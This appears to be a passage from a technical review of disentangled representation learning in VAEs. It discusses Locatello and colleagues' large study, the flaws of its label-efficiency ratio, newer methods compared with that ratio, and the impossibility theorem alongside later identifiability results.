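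### How much the method mattered

No method was consistently the best. On each data set, the six methods' ranges of scores overlapped heavily, and a run with a poor regularization strength often beat one with a good strength because of its random seed.

Locatello and colleagues tried to predict a model's score from the way it was trained. The objective alone explained 37% of the variance in scores, averaged over metrics and data sets. The objective and the regularization strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, and a practitioner has no reason to prefer one seed over another.

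These averages hide large differences. The objective alone explained 89% of the variance in the BetaVAE score on Scream-dSprites, but 1% on Cars3D. For DCI disentanglement, the score they later recommended, the seed mattered less than the average suggests:

| Data set | Objective alone | Objective and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 41% | 77% | 23% |
| Color-dSprites | 39% | 80% | 20% |
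| Noisy-dSprites | 21% | 42% | 58% |
| Scream-dSprites | 50% | 74% | 26% |
| SmallNORB | 71% | 89% | 11% |
| Cars3D | 36% | 69% | 31% |
| Shapes3D | 21% | 78% | 22% |

According to the study, seeds and strengths "seem to matter more than the model". That is true of the two together, but the averages don't show that strength alone matters more than the objective. The objective explained 37%, and adding the strength raised the explained share by only 22 points. The more robust finding is that someone who trains a single model with a well-regarded method cannot be confident of getting a disentangled code.

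Later evidence suggests that the effect of the seed depends on the method. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) compares similar models over several seeds. DCI scores varied little for FactorVAE and β-TCVAE but much more for the β-VAE and DIP-VAE-II, especially on dSprites. On Shapes3D, the standard deviation of DCI was at most 0.088 for every method.

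### Choosing a model without labels

To avoid an unlucky seed, a practitioner could train 50 models and keep the best, but picking the best with disentanglement scores requires the true factor values. Someone who has those values could use them in training instead. Locatello and colleagues therefore looked for ways to choose a model without labels for the new data set.

They first looked for rules of thumb, such as a strength that usually works for a given method, and found none that held across data sets. Quantities that need no labels, including the reconstruction error, the size of the penalty and the estimated total correlation, were no more reliable. Some correlated with some disentanglement scores, but not consistently.

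Their last idea was to find good settings on a data set with labels and reuse them on other data sets. They compared the chosen settings with random ones under a new seed, as in the test of how far the scores agree, but also did so on a different data set. The table gives the 2019 figures for the share of 10,000 trials in which the chosen settings did at least as well as the random ones.

| | Same data set | Different data set |
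|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Comparing two random choices would give 50%, or slightly more because ties count as successes. The 80.7% is therefore a real advantage, but it requires labels for the same data set that one wants to work on without labels. Most of the advantage disappears when both the data set and the score change. In the 2020 version of the study, the figure for that case is 52.7%. Settings transferred well between dSprites and Color-dSprites, which are nearly the same data. Even with good settings, one still has to choose among random seeds.

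Choosing a model's settings without labels is still a problem. Duan and colleagues proposed a heuristic in 2019, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking, which prefers settings that produce similar codes from different seeds. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses it to tune a model, but still describes unsupervised selection as "notoriously difficult". *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) avoids the problem by tuning each method with ground-truth scores where they are available, and chooses its β-VAE and FactorVAE baselines by MIG. This is a fair way to compare the methods at their best, but it gives little indication of the results a user without labels would get.

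### Independent codes with correlated means

All six methods encourage the dimensions of the noisy code to be uncorrelated, at least indirectly, and by and large they succeed. The downstream learner, however, reads the means. To compare the two, Locatello and colleagues encoded 10,000 images with each model, fitted a multivariate bell curve to the codes, and computed its total correlation. For a bell curve this is

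$$\mathrm{TC} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det R,$$

where $R$ is the matrix of correlations between the dimensions. It is 0 if nothing correlates and grows without limit as dimensions become copies of each other.

As the penalties got stronger, the correlation between the means rose substantially for the β-VAE and β-TCVAE, and less for FactorVAE. DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty acts on the means, kept their correlation low. DIP-VAE-II did so on Shapes3D, but not on dSprites.

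Two dimensions of a code can be almost uncorrelated with the encoder's noise included and strongly correlated once it is removed. Suppose two dimensions are almost unused. Each has a mean of $0.1s$, where $s$ is a shared signal with variance 1, and the encoder adds independent noise of variance 1 to each. The means are identical, so they correlate perfectly. In the noisy codes, the shared signal accounts for only 0.01 of a variance of 1.01, so the correlation is about 0.01. A penalty on the noisy codes is therefore barely affected by the overlap. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) analyses this gap between the noisy codes and the means in more detail.

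Unused dimensions seem to be a large part of the explanation. Bonheme and Grzes reported in 2023 that the high correlations in the means involve dimensions the model hardly uses, and *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (2026) reproduces the finding. The average absolute correlation among the dimensions in active use was about 0.03 to 0.04. The unused dimensions correlated with each other and with the active ones at 0.17 to 0.23.

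This makes the 2019 finding less damaging than it first looks, because the means can be correlated even if the useful dimensions don't mix factors. But the unused dimensions can still do harm, because a decision tree only checks whether a number is above or below a threshold, and so can use a faint signal as easily as a strong one. It is unclear how much this affects a classifier trained on a hundred labels. Locatello and colleagues found that the rank correlation between total correlation and downstream accuracy ranged from mildly negative to mildly positive, depending on the data set.

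### The downstream test

The test of label savings used the simplest tasks available, predicting the factors themselves. For each of the trained models, it went as follows.

1. Draw random factor values and the matching images, and encode the images with the frozen encoder. The representation is the ten means.
2. For each factor, train a separate classifier to predict its value from the representation. Do this with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled examples.
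3. Measure the accuracy on fresh images (5,000 according to one passage in the paper, 10,000 according to another) and average it over the factors.

They ran this procedure with two kinds of classifier. One was logistic regression, a linear method whose regularisation strength they chose by five-fold cross-validation. The other was gradient boosted trees, with the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard software library. Comparing the two is useful because linear mixing should have little effect on logistic regression and a much larger effect on the trees.

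Accuracy alone doesn't measure how quickly a classifier learns, so they also defined a statistical efficiency score:

$$\text{statistical efficiency}=\frac{\text{average accuracy with 100 labels}}{\text{average accuracy with 10,000 labels}}.$$

A code on which the classifier reaches 45% accuracy with 100 labels and 90% with 10,000 has an efficiency of 0.5. If disentanglement saves labels, they reasoned, more disentangled models should lose less accuracy when labels are scarce, and their efficiency should be closer to 1. (They noted that this is not what learning theory means by sample complexity.)

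### Better accuracy, but no reliable gain in efficiency

On dSprites and its variants, and to some degree on Shapes3D, models with higher disentanglement scores had higher downstream accuracy. This held for every score except Modularity. On other data sets, such as Cars3D, the correlation was weaker or absent. In *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, Locatello (2021) suggests that Cars3D may be harder because one of its factors has many more possible values than the others.

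Efficiency was another matter. Across the data sets, higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher statistical efficiency, for either kind of classifier.

These results are compatible. Suppose one code allows 40% accuracy with 100 labels and 80% with 10,000, and a more disentangled one allows 50% and 100%. Both have an efficiency of 0.5, but the second is more accurate at both sizes, and someone with only 100 labels would much prefer it. The ratio can also be high because accuracy is low even with 10,000 labels, as it was for some AnnealedVAE models on Scream-dSprites.

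The correlation with accuracy is not clear evidence for disentanglement either, because the scores may partly measure informativeness, as Locatello and colleagues pointed out. For example, if a code has lost the object's shape, even the best dimension for shape contains little information about it, so the gap for that factor is small and MIG falls. A classifier can't predict the shape from such a code either. MIG and accuracy would then rise and fall together across models, even if separating the factors made no difference to the classifier.

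According to Locatello, disentanglement scores, and DCI disentanglement in particular, generally correlated better with the accuracy of the boosted trees, because trees do better when each factor lines up with a single dimension. We would expect this correlation if separation helps this kind of learner. However, the study also computed DCI from boosted trees trained on 10,000 examples, so the score and the downstream test use much of the same method.

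### The exception on Shapes3D

In 2020 the same group published an enlarged version in a journal. It covers over 14,000 models and adds another disentanglement score (IRS) and an eighth data set, MPI3D, which consists of real images of a robotic arm. The conclusion about efficiency was again negative, but Locatello and colleagues now described an exception in the main text. On Shapes3D, with boosted trees, models with higher DCI disentanglement and higher MIG had better statistical efficiency, and the same was true to some extent on Cars3D. They saw no such pattern with logistic regression.

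The researchers divided the models into three groups by DCI score, and again by MIG, and plotted accuracy against the number of labels. The more disentangled groups tended to be more accurate with boosted trees and 100 labels. This result is closer to the original promise than the ratio is, because it measures the accuracy someone with few labels would get. But groups with different scores may also differ in informativeness, so the plots don't isolate the effect of separating the factors.

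The exception already appeared in the appendix of the 2019 paper, but the main text showed the efficiency plot for dSprites, where no relationship was visible. The 2020 journal version mainly made the exception more prominent.

With two classifiers, several scores and seven or eight data sets, a few combinations could show a positive relationship by chance, but there are reasons to expect one for trees on Shapes3D. Trees are the learner that should benefit most from separated dimensions, and some models came close to separating the factors on Shapes3D, such as the one with a DCI of 0.94 in the comparison of scores. The benefit may therefore depend on having both a suitable learner and a code that is good enough for it.

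Researchers still use the ratio. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* reports it with boosted trees on Shapes3D and on MPI3D-toy, a simulated version of the robotic-arm data. Its method has a modest advantage over DyGA on Shapes3D, but the 2019 study had already found a link with that data set and learner, so the advantage is weak evidence against the negative results elsewhere.

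### Limits and a change of wording

Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment was narrow. The images were mostly synthetic. Each data set had a small number of discrete factors, all independent and uniformly distributed, with no hidden variable influencing more than one of them. They tried only one convolutional architecture and did not vary the number of latent dimensions, the optimiser or the batch size. Some methods might have done better with other regularisation strengths. For uniformity, they also trained the β-TCVAE with batches of 64 images, although its inventors had used 2,048.

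They gave two reasons for caution about the downstream result. The models did not reliably produce disentangled codes, so models trained with some labels might behave differently. The test also covered only one kind of usefulness and left out others, such as interpretability and fairness. In 2020 they added that disentanglement is mostly about how a code stores information, and that tasks that rely explicitly on that structure are more likely to benefit.

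That last point is debatable when applied to the original argument about labels. If the factors are perfectly separated, a learner needs only one of the ten dimensions to predict a factor. It is hard to think of a task where separation should do more to help the learner find the relevant information. But with only ten dimensions to search, separation may not have been able to reduce the number of labels needed by much.

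According to the 2019 abstract, increased disentanglement "does not seem to lead to a decreased sample complexity". In the 2020 abstract, it "does not seem to necessarily lead" to one, and "necessarily" was also added to the paper's conclusion.

Readers could easily take the 2019 sentence as a general claim that disentanglement doesn't save labels, which the exception on Shapes3D already contradicts. The 2020 claim is only that higher scores don't guarantee a saving. This is a weaker claim, but the evidence supports it much better. In 2019 the group knew of no earlier work that compellingly showed disentangled representations to be useful, but in 2020 they cited such evidence from newer research on abstract visual reasoning and fairness. Looking back in 2021, Locatello called the original result surprising and concluded that no single structural property is likely to help with every task.

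### Failing to find a benefit

The study had 1,800 models per data set, so if high scores had brought large label savings on every data set, it would very probably have found them. The null result is therefore fairly strong evidence against a practical recipe many people had in mind, which was to train one of these methods on unlabelled images, get a high disentanglement score, and expect to need fewer labels.

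It is much weaker evidence that separating the factors has no benefit. One reason is measurement error. Suppose the true separation of the factors and the true saving in labels have a correlation of 0.6 across models, but the study observes both through noisy measures. If half of the variance in each measure reflects real differences between models and the rest is independent noise, the expected correlation between the measures is

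$$0.6\times\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}=0.3 .$$

These numbers are illustrative, but both measures are noisy in practice. Different disentanglement scores rank the same models differently, and accuracy with 100 labels depends on which 100 images the classifier is trained on. A moderate benefit could therefore look like a weak, unreliable trend. Training more models makes the estimate of 0.3 more precise but does not raise it to 0.6.

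The range of disentanglement among the models also matters. If every code on a data set mixes its factors, comparing them shows only whether slightly less mixing helps. The benefit might appear only when a factor is almost entirely in one dimension, in which case a data set without such models would not show it.

The models also differ in more than disentanglement. A stronger β-VAE penalty may separate the factors better but remove information about them, and the lost information could cancel out the gain in accuracy from better separation. The efficiency ratio can be biased the other way, because a code that has lost information may have a ratio close to 1. A plot of efficiency against disentanglement combines these effects.

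Showing that separation has no benefit would require comparing codes that contain the same information but range from thoroughly mixed to fully separated, and finding that even the largest plausible effect on the number of labels is too small to matter. Locatello and colleagues instead reported rank correlations and scatter plots for the models that the six methods happened to produce, and claimed only that they had not observed a reliable improvement.

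## What it means to need fewer labels

The 2019 null result is about one ratio, accuracy with 100 labels divided by accuracy with 10,000. Someone paying for labels usually wants to know, for example, how many labels a classifier needs to be good enough, or how accurate it can be with the labels already available. The ratio can rank representations differently from either of these measures, and a representation can even get a higher ratio by losing information.

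### Four measures

Let $a(n)$ be the accuracy of a classifier trained on $n$ labelled examples, averaged over many random draws of those examples. The plot of $a(n)$ against $n$ is the learning curve. A claim that a representation saves labels can mean any of the following.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Sample complexity | the smallest $n$ at which $a(n)$ reaches a target, such as 75% |
| Accuracy with few labels | $a(100)$ |
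| Share of final accuracy retained (the 2019 ratio) | $a(100)/a(10{,}000)$ |
| Training speed | the number of training steps to reach a target, with new examples at every step |

Learning theory defines sample complexity by a guarantee instead of an average. *Learning Fingerprints for Medical Time Series with Redundancy-Constrained Information Maximization* (2026), which applies the idea to disentangled codes, defines it as the minimum number of examples $m(\epsilon,\delta)$ that keeps the error at or below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. Whether the definition uses a guarantee or an average, it counts the labels needed to reach a fixed accuracy, whereas the 2019 ratio compares the accuracies reached with two fixed numbers of labels.

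Counting training steps is a reasonable way to measure label use when a program can generate unlimited labelled examples. If every step uses 32 new examples, 1,000 steps use 32,000 labels. But this learner sees each example only once, whereas a learner with only 100 labelled images would train on each one many times. The number of steps also depends on the optimiser and its settings. A representation that halves the training steps therefore doesn't necessarily halve the number of labels needed.

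To see how the measures can conflict, consider two models.

| | 100 labels | 10,000 labels | Ratio | Labels needed for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 55% | 0.91 | more than 10,000 |
| Model B | 80% | 98% | 0.82 | at most 100 |

Model B is far more accurate at both sizes, so nobody would choose model A to save labels. Yet model A has the higher ratio, because its accuracy has little room to improve.

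If one code's learning curve is above another's at every training set size, that code is more accurate with few labels and needs no more labels to reach any target accuracy. Accuracy and sample complexity can therefore rank two codes differently only if their curves cross. The ratio can rank the worse code higher even when the curves don't cross.

### How losing information raises the ratio

Accuracy with 100 labels depends on how quickly the classifier learns and on how much information the code contains. Dividing it by the accuracy with 10,000 labels is a reasonable attempt to remove the second influence. The division is harmless when all codes reach the same accuracy with 10,000 labels, since the ratio then ranks them exactly as $a(100)$ does, but it causes problems when those accuracies differ.

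In Cars3D, for example, the images show 183 car models from 24 directions and 4 elevations, and the downstream task treats every value as a separate class. Suppose a code separates these three factors perfectly, and a classifier correctly recognises every value that appears in its training data. A random set of 100 images contains, on average, about 42% of the car models, so the classifier's accuracy on that factor is at most about 42%. Averaged over the three factors, its accuracy is about 80%. With 10,000 labels it is 100%, so the ratio of the two accuracies is about 0.80.

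If we remove only the car model from the code, the classifier has to guess the model, and its average accuracy is about 66% with 100 labels and 67% with 10,000. The ratio of the two accuracies rises to 0.99, even though the classifier learns the other two factors exactly as fast as before and the code is clearly worse.

In the study by Locatello and colleagues, the AnnealedVAE models with high efficiency ratios on Scream-dSprites, and to some degree on Noisy-dSprites, had them because their accuracy was low throughout. A code with little information about the factors usually also has a low MIG, so such models would combine poor disentanglement scores with high efficiency and lower the correlation between the two.

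### How far the null result depends on the ratio

The accuracy plots in the 2020 version allow a partial check. With boosted trees and 100 labels, the groups of models with higher DCI or MIG tended to be more accurate. If such a group is also more accurate at the larger training sizes, it needs fewer labels than a lower-scoring group to reach any accuracy that both attain, whatever the ratio is.

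So the null result depends heavily on using the ratio. If the study had used accuracy with few labels as its main measure, it would probably have reported a mixed result, with a positive association on dSprites and its variants, a weaker one on Shapes3D, and little on the other data sets. A weak association on Cars3D would be unsurprising, since a classifier can't name car models that never appear among the 100 labelled images, however the code is arranged.

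A mixed result would still not have shown that separating the factors saves labels, because accuracy also depends on how much information the representation carries about them. Dividing the accuracy reached with few labels by the final accuracy can give a more informative representation a lower score, since a higher final accuracy lowers the ratio, even though the division seems to control for informativeness.

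On Shapes3D with boosted trees, the two measures agreed, and both favoured the more disentangled models. The measures may have agreed because most models there kept nearly all the information about the factors, so dividing by final accuracy changed little. If so, this exception deserves more weight than one positive result among many, because the ratio works best on this data set.

Friede, Reimers and colleagues (2023) later got a more positive result with the same ratio in *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations*. They replaced the bell curve in each dimension of a VAE with a choice among ordered categories. They compared six disentanglement scores on six data sets and reported that only a high MIG was reliably associated with a higher ratio. Picking one score out of six after seeing the results leaves some room for chance. But codes with a high MIG tend to be informative, so the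 ratio's bias probably worked against this finding. The new models may also have covered a wider range of disentanglement. On MPI3D, the median MIG was 30.5% for FactorVAE with categories and 11.1% for the ordinary version.

### Comparisons between newer methods

Recent papers use the ratio mainly to compare their own method with earlier ones. In *Disentangling Disentangled Representations*, Jun, Park and colleagues (2024) trained boosted trees with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels, and reported the accuracies at 100 and 1,000 labels as fractions of the accuracy at 10,000. Their method, DyGA, learns its code together with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* follows the same protocol. Its figures for 100 labels are below, with the DCI disentanglement scores.

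| Method | Shapes3D: DCI | Shapes3D: ratio | MPI3D-toy: DCI | MPI3D-toy: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisDiff | 0.723 | 0.732 | 0.337 | 0.700 |
| FDAE | 0.917 | 0.746 | 0.528 | 0.745 |
| EncDiff | 0.969 | 0.772 | 0.685 | 0.701 |
| DyGA | 0.938 | 0.863 | 0.627 | 0.757 |
| Flow matching | 0.977 | 0.890 | 0.710 | 0.759 |

The flow-matching method scores 2.7 points higher than DyGA on Shapes3D. On MPI3D-toy the two are practically tied, since the standard deviation of the flow-matching score is 0.012.

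Neither paper gives the accuracies behind these ratios, and a lead of this size could disappear once they are known. For example, a code that retains 89.0% of a final accuracy of 96% is only as accurate with 100 labels as one that retains 86.3% of 99%. On Shapes3D, though, the lead is probably real. Final accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so DyGA's accuracy with 100 labels is at most 86.3%. The flow-matching code has a DCI informativeness of 0.999 on this data set, which suggests a final accuracy close to 100% and therefore about 89% with 100 labels.

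These results don't show whether disentanglement causes the lead. Across the five methods, the rank correlation between DCI and the ratio is 0.9 on Shapes3D and 0.7 on MPI3D-toy. Both correlations are in the direction originally expected, but with five methods a correlation of at least 0.7 arises by chance about 12% of the time. The methods also differ in much besides disentanglement, including how they generate images and structure their codes. On MPI3D-toy, EncDiff has twice the DCI score of DisDiff but almost exactly the same ratio.

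The comparison between EncDiff and DyGA is more informative, because Jun and colleagues treat EncDiff as their base model. DyGA has a lower DCI score than EncDiff on both data sets but a higher ratio. Its FactorVAE score is higher on MPI3D-toy and almost equal on Shapes3D. DyGA adds a step that pulls the codes for each value of a factor into a cluster, so that red objects, for example, end up close together and away from blue ones. With tight clusters, a few labelled red objects may be enough for a tree to find a good threshold, even if the code separates colour from shape no better than before. Jun and colleagues attribute the improvement to this separation of values within a factor.

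A better test would change one part of a method at a time. The flow-matching paper does this by removing a penalty on overlap between the factors, which lowers DCI from 0.977 to 0.946 on Shapes3D and from 0.710 to 0.637 on MPI3D-toy. But it reports only disentanglement scores for the version without the penalty. Training the same trees on both versions would have shown whether the ratio, or better still the accuracy, also drops.

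### Better designs

The simplest improvement is to report the whole learning curve. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) does this for three representations of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits: the raw pixels, the code of a VAE trained on MNIST, and features from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The table gives the loss, where lower is better, and the number of labels needed to reduce it to 0.1.

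| Representation | Loss, 60 labels | Loss, 31,936 labels | Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| VAE code | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |

The VAE code is the best of the three with 60 labels and the worst with 31,936. It is a good choice for someone who will never have more than 60 labels, and a bad one for someone who needs a loss of 0.1. Whitney and colleagues recommend fixing the target in advance, and reporting only a lower bound if there isn't enough data to reach it. With $L(n)$ for the average loss after $n$ labels and $\varepsilon$ for the target, they also propose the sum

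$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\;L(n)-\varepsilon\big),$$

which distinguishes codes that reach the target with the same number of labels but have different losses before that.

*Causal Foundation Models* (2025) reports the saving as an amount of training data, which is the form a practitioner would want. It describes a model of starlight that separates a star's properties from the effects of the measuring instrument. A small network trained to predict a stellar property from the star's part of the code did at least as well as one that used an unseparated code and ten times as much training data. The two codes also came from different training procedures, so separation may not be the only cause of the saving.

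A comparison isolates the effect of separation only if the codes contain the same information. One way to ensure this is to rotate a well-separated code so that each dimension of the new code mixes several old ones. The rotation is reversible and preserves the distances between images, so if the same learner needs more labels on the rotated code, the mixing must be responsible. For trained models, a rougher option is to compare only those with nearly equal accuracy at 10,000 labels. Ideally their accuracy should match on each factor, since two codes can have the same average accuracy but have lost different factors.

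A comparison should also use more than one random draw of labelled images. Whitney and colleagues averaged each point on the MNIST curves over eight random training sets and network initialisations. Suppose the accuracy with 100 labels has a standard deviation of 4 points between draws. With one independent draw for each of two codes, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of $4\sqrt{2}\approx 5.7$ points, so a true advantage of 3 points would be indistinguishable from chance. Twenty draws for each code reduce the standard error to about 1.3 points. Using the same labelled images for both codes usually reduces it further, because an unlucky draw then tends to lower both accuracies.

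## Whether the factors can be recovered without labels

Locatello and colleagues may have found no reliable label saving in 2019 because few of their models separated the factors well. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) reports median scores for 9,000 models from the same six methods. On dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and MPI3D, no method had a median DCI disentanglement score above 0.33. The best median on Shapes3D was 0.71, and Shapes3D is also where more disentangled models had better statistical efficiency with boosted trees.

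The scores are low partly because images alone don't determine the factors. A method can recover them only if its assumptions happen to suit the data, or if it gets extra information, such as labels, the order of frames in a video, or pairs of related images.

### The impossibility theorem

The 2019 paper proves this for independent factors. Let $z=(z_1,\dots,z_d)$ be two or more factors with density $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$, from the factors' range to itself, such that

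$$P(f(z)\le u)=P(z\le u)\ \text{ for all } u,\qquad \frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0\ \text{ for all } i,j \text{ and almost all } u.$$

The new coordinates $f(z)$ have the same distribution as the factors, so they are also independent, but each coordinate depends on every factor.

The simplest case is two factors, say size and horizontal position, that each follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

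$$w_1=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad w_2=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The factors' joint density, $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, depends only on the distance from the origin, and rotation preserves that distance. So the rotated coordinates $w_1$ and $w_2$ are also independent standard normal variables. But if the size stays at 1 while the position moves from 0 to 1, both rotated coordinates change, from (0.71, 0.71) to (0, 1.41).

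If a decoder turns size and position into an image, a second decoder could take $w_1$ and $w_2$, rotate them back, and do the same. Given standard normal inputs, the two decoders produce the same distribution of images. No one can tell from the images alone which decoder made them, and an encoder that separates $z_1$ from $z_2$ mixes $w_1$ with $w_2$. The usual prior of a VAE is also standard normal, so the prior alone gives no reason to prefer size and position over their mixtures.

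### The proof for other distributions

Rotating factors that aren't normally distributed usually changes their joint distribution. For example, two independent uniform factors fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees makes a diamond. The proof avoids this by transforming the factors to be normal before rotating them.

1. Replace each factor by its cumulative probability, $g_i(u_i)=P(z_i\le u_i)$. The result is uniform between 0 and 1.
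2. Apply the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, $h_i=\psi^{-1}$, to each coordinate. The result is standard normal.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The result is again independent and standard normal.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distributions.

Together the steps give

$$f(u)=g^{-1}\big(h^{-1}(A\,h(g(u)))\big).$$

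Every step except the third acts on each coordinate separately and preserves its order. By the chain rule, $\partial f_i/\partial u_j$ is therefore $A_{ij}$ times some positive numbers, so it isn't zero.

It remains to find suitable matrices. Locatello and colleagues use a Householder matrix, which reflects space in a plane. They choose any $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 and set

$$v_1=\sqrt{\alpha},\qquad v_i=\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{d-1}}\ \ (i\ge 2),\qquad A=I-2vv^{T}.$$

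The diagonal entries are $1-2v_i^2$ and the others are $-2v_iv_j$, none of which is zero. (The 2019 paper and the 2020 journal version both have $-v_iv_j$, without the 2, but the proof only requires these entries to be nonzero.) With five factors and $\alpha=0.2$, each new coordinate is 0.6 times one factor minus 0.4 times each of the other four, on the normal scale. Every other choice of $\alpha$ gives a different matrix, so there are infinitely many functions $f$.

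For two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, the procedure with the 45-degree rotation works out as follows.

| Factors | As normal variables | After rotation | Back to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.84, 0.50) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.76, 0.76) |
| (0.84, 0.84) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0.50, 0.92) |

Each row changes one factor from the row above, and both final coordinates change. Yet over all possible inputs, the final coordinates fill the square as evenly as the factors do.

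### What the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out a method that is guaranteed to recover the factors from unlabelled data of any kind. Such a method would have to succeed both when the factors are size and position and when they are mixtures of the two, although the images are identical in both cases. Collecting more images doesn't help, because even knowing their exact distribution would not distinguish the two cases.

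However, a method can succeed on particular data. Locatello and colleagues say this takes inductive biases of two kinds: the model has to be biased toward a particular solution, and that solution has to be the true one for the data. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the 2019 models had to fail. The evidence that they often did is empirical and includes the large differences between random seeds.

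The theorem also has no direct implication for labels. In the normal case, for instance, a linear classifier can simply undo the rotation.

The theorem covers only independent factors with a density, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones. It doesn't cover the benchmark factors, which take discrete values, but the same difficulty arises there. If all combinations of factor values are equally likely, reshuffling which code stands for which combination leaves the codes equally likely.

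### The older result from independent component analysis

Researchers in independent component analysis (ICA) had known about the problem for 20 years. ICA tries to recover independent signals from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from several microphones. If the mixing is linear and the signals are normal, rotating the signals doesn't change the distribution of the data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that signals can be recovered from linear mixtures if they are not normal. The square and the diamond show why. In the diamond, a point at the far left or right must be halfway up, so its two coordinates depend on each other. Only turning the diamond back into a square makes them independent.

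When signals are mixed nonlinearly, independence alone is not enough to recover them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that without limits on the mixing function, there are always infinitely many sets of independent components. For example, one can take any observed variable as the first component and, as the second, another variable's rank among all cases with the same value of the first. This rank is uniformly distributed whatever the first value is, so the two components are independent, but they need not be related to the original signals.

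Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is consistent with this work and may not surprise people who know it. They think the main novelty is their explicit construction of codes in which every coordinate mixes every factor.

### Assumptions about geometry

Horan, Richardson and Weiss replied in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (2021) that two fairly general assumptions are enough to recover the factors without labels. The factors must be far enough from normal for linear ICA to work. The mapping from factors to images must also be locally isometric, meaning that a small step in the factors moves the image by the same distance, whatever the step's direction. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the factors, this condition is $J^{T}J=I$.

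Local isometry excludes the theorem's counterexamples for non-normal factors. In the table above, $f$ stretches some regions of the square and squeezes others, so a decoder that starts from the new coordinates can't be locally isometric if the original one was. The only changes of coordinates left are rotations, reflections and shifts. Linear ICA can detect a rotation of non-normal factors, as with the diamond. (The proof also allows each factor to be on a different scale, such as the logarithm of position, provided some rescaling makes the mapping isometric.)

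The method finds each image's nearest neighbours by pixel distance and computes the main directions of variation within each neighbourhood. An older algorithm, Hessian eigenmaps, combines these local directions into one set of coordinates, which match the factors up to a linear transformation. Independent component analysis (ICA) then undoes that transformation.

Horan and colleagues tested this on eight sets of 3,000 realistic generated images, with two properties varying in each set. The method recovered the factors in all eight, while ordinary autoencoders did no better than principal component analysis, a linear method. For cats that varied in pose and fur colour, the average correlation between recovered and true factors was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders.

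This result is a counterexample to the idea that unsupervised disentanglement never works, but the conditions were favourable, with only two factors, both uniformly distributed. With 3,000 images, two factors can each take about 55 values, and covering six factors as densely would take 27 billion images. Some factors also don't vary smoothly, such as shape when it can be a heart, oval or square. Horan and colleagues also point out that almost any smooth family of images has an approximately isometric description. It remains unclear whether that description uses the factors someone wants.

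A 2026 result weakens the assumptions considerably. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, require only that different factors change the image in orthogonal directions,

$$\Big(\frac{\partial x}{\partial z_i}\Big)^{T}\frac{\partial x}{\partial z_j}=0\quad\text{for } i\neq j,$$

plus a technical condition on how these directions turn when several factors change together. The changes may differ in size. The factors may even depend on each other, as long as every combination of their values can occur.

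The pixel changes from growing a white square and from moving it right are orthogonal. Growing brightens pixels along both the left and right edges, while moving brightens the right edge and darkens the left, so the products of the two changes cancel when summed over the image. But moving right and moving up are not orthogonal for an oval whose long axis points up and to the right, and dSprites contains many tilted ovals. Moving such an oval right brightens its lower right side and darkens its upper left side, and moving it up does the reverse.

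The requirement that all combinations of factor values occur settles a different ambiguity. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a rectangular field. One can describe its position by length and width or by distance and angle from a corner. Both descriptions are orthogonal, but only length and width can take every combination of values. If the field were a slice of a ring, the requirement would pick distance and angle instead. The recovered factors therefore depend on the range of the data and may not match what people would call the factors.

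Simon and colleagues present the result as a challenge to the "prevailing impossibility claims". It shows that the factors can in principle be recovered from a much wider class of data, though it doesn't contradict the 2019 theorem, which concerns arbitrary data. They trained 720 models, half of them with a penalty for non-orthogonal directions, on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. All the models fitted the data equally well, but only those with the penalty recovered the factors, often almost perfectly. The data were built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the experiment confirms the theory but doesn't show that photographs satisfy those assumptions.

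### Why VAEs sometimes succeed anyway

In the same paper, Simon and colleagues attribute the partial success of VAEs to the noise as well as the prior, because a VAE adds noise independently to each dimension. The prior is the usual explanation, but the 45-degree rotation shows that it can't distinguish separated codes from mixed ones.

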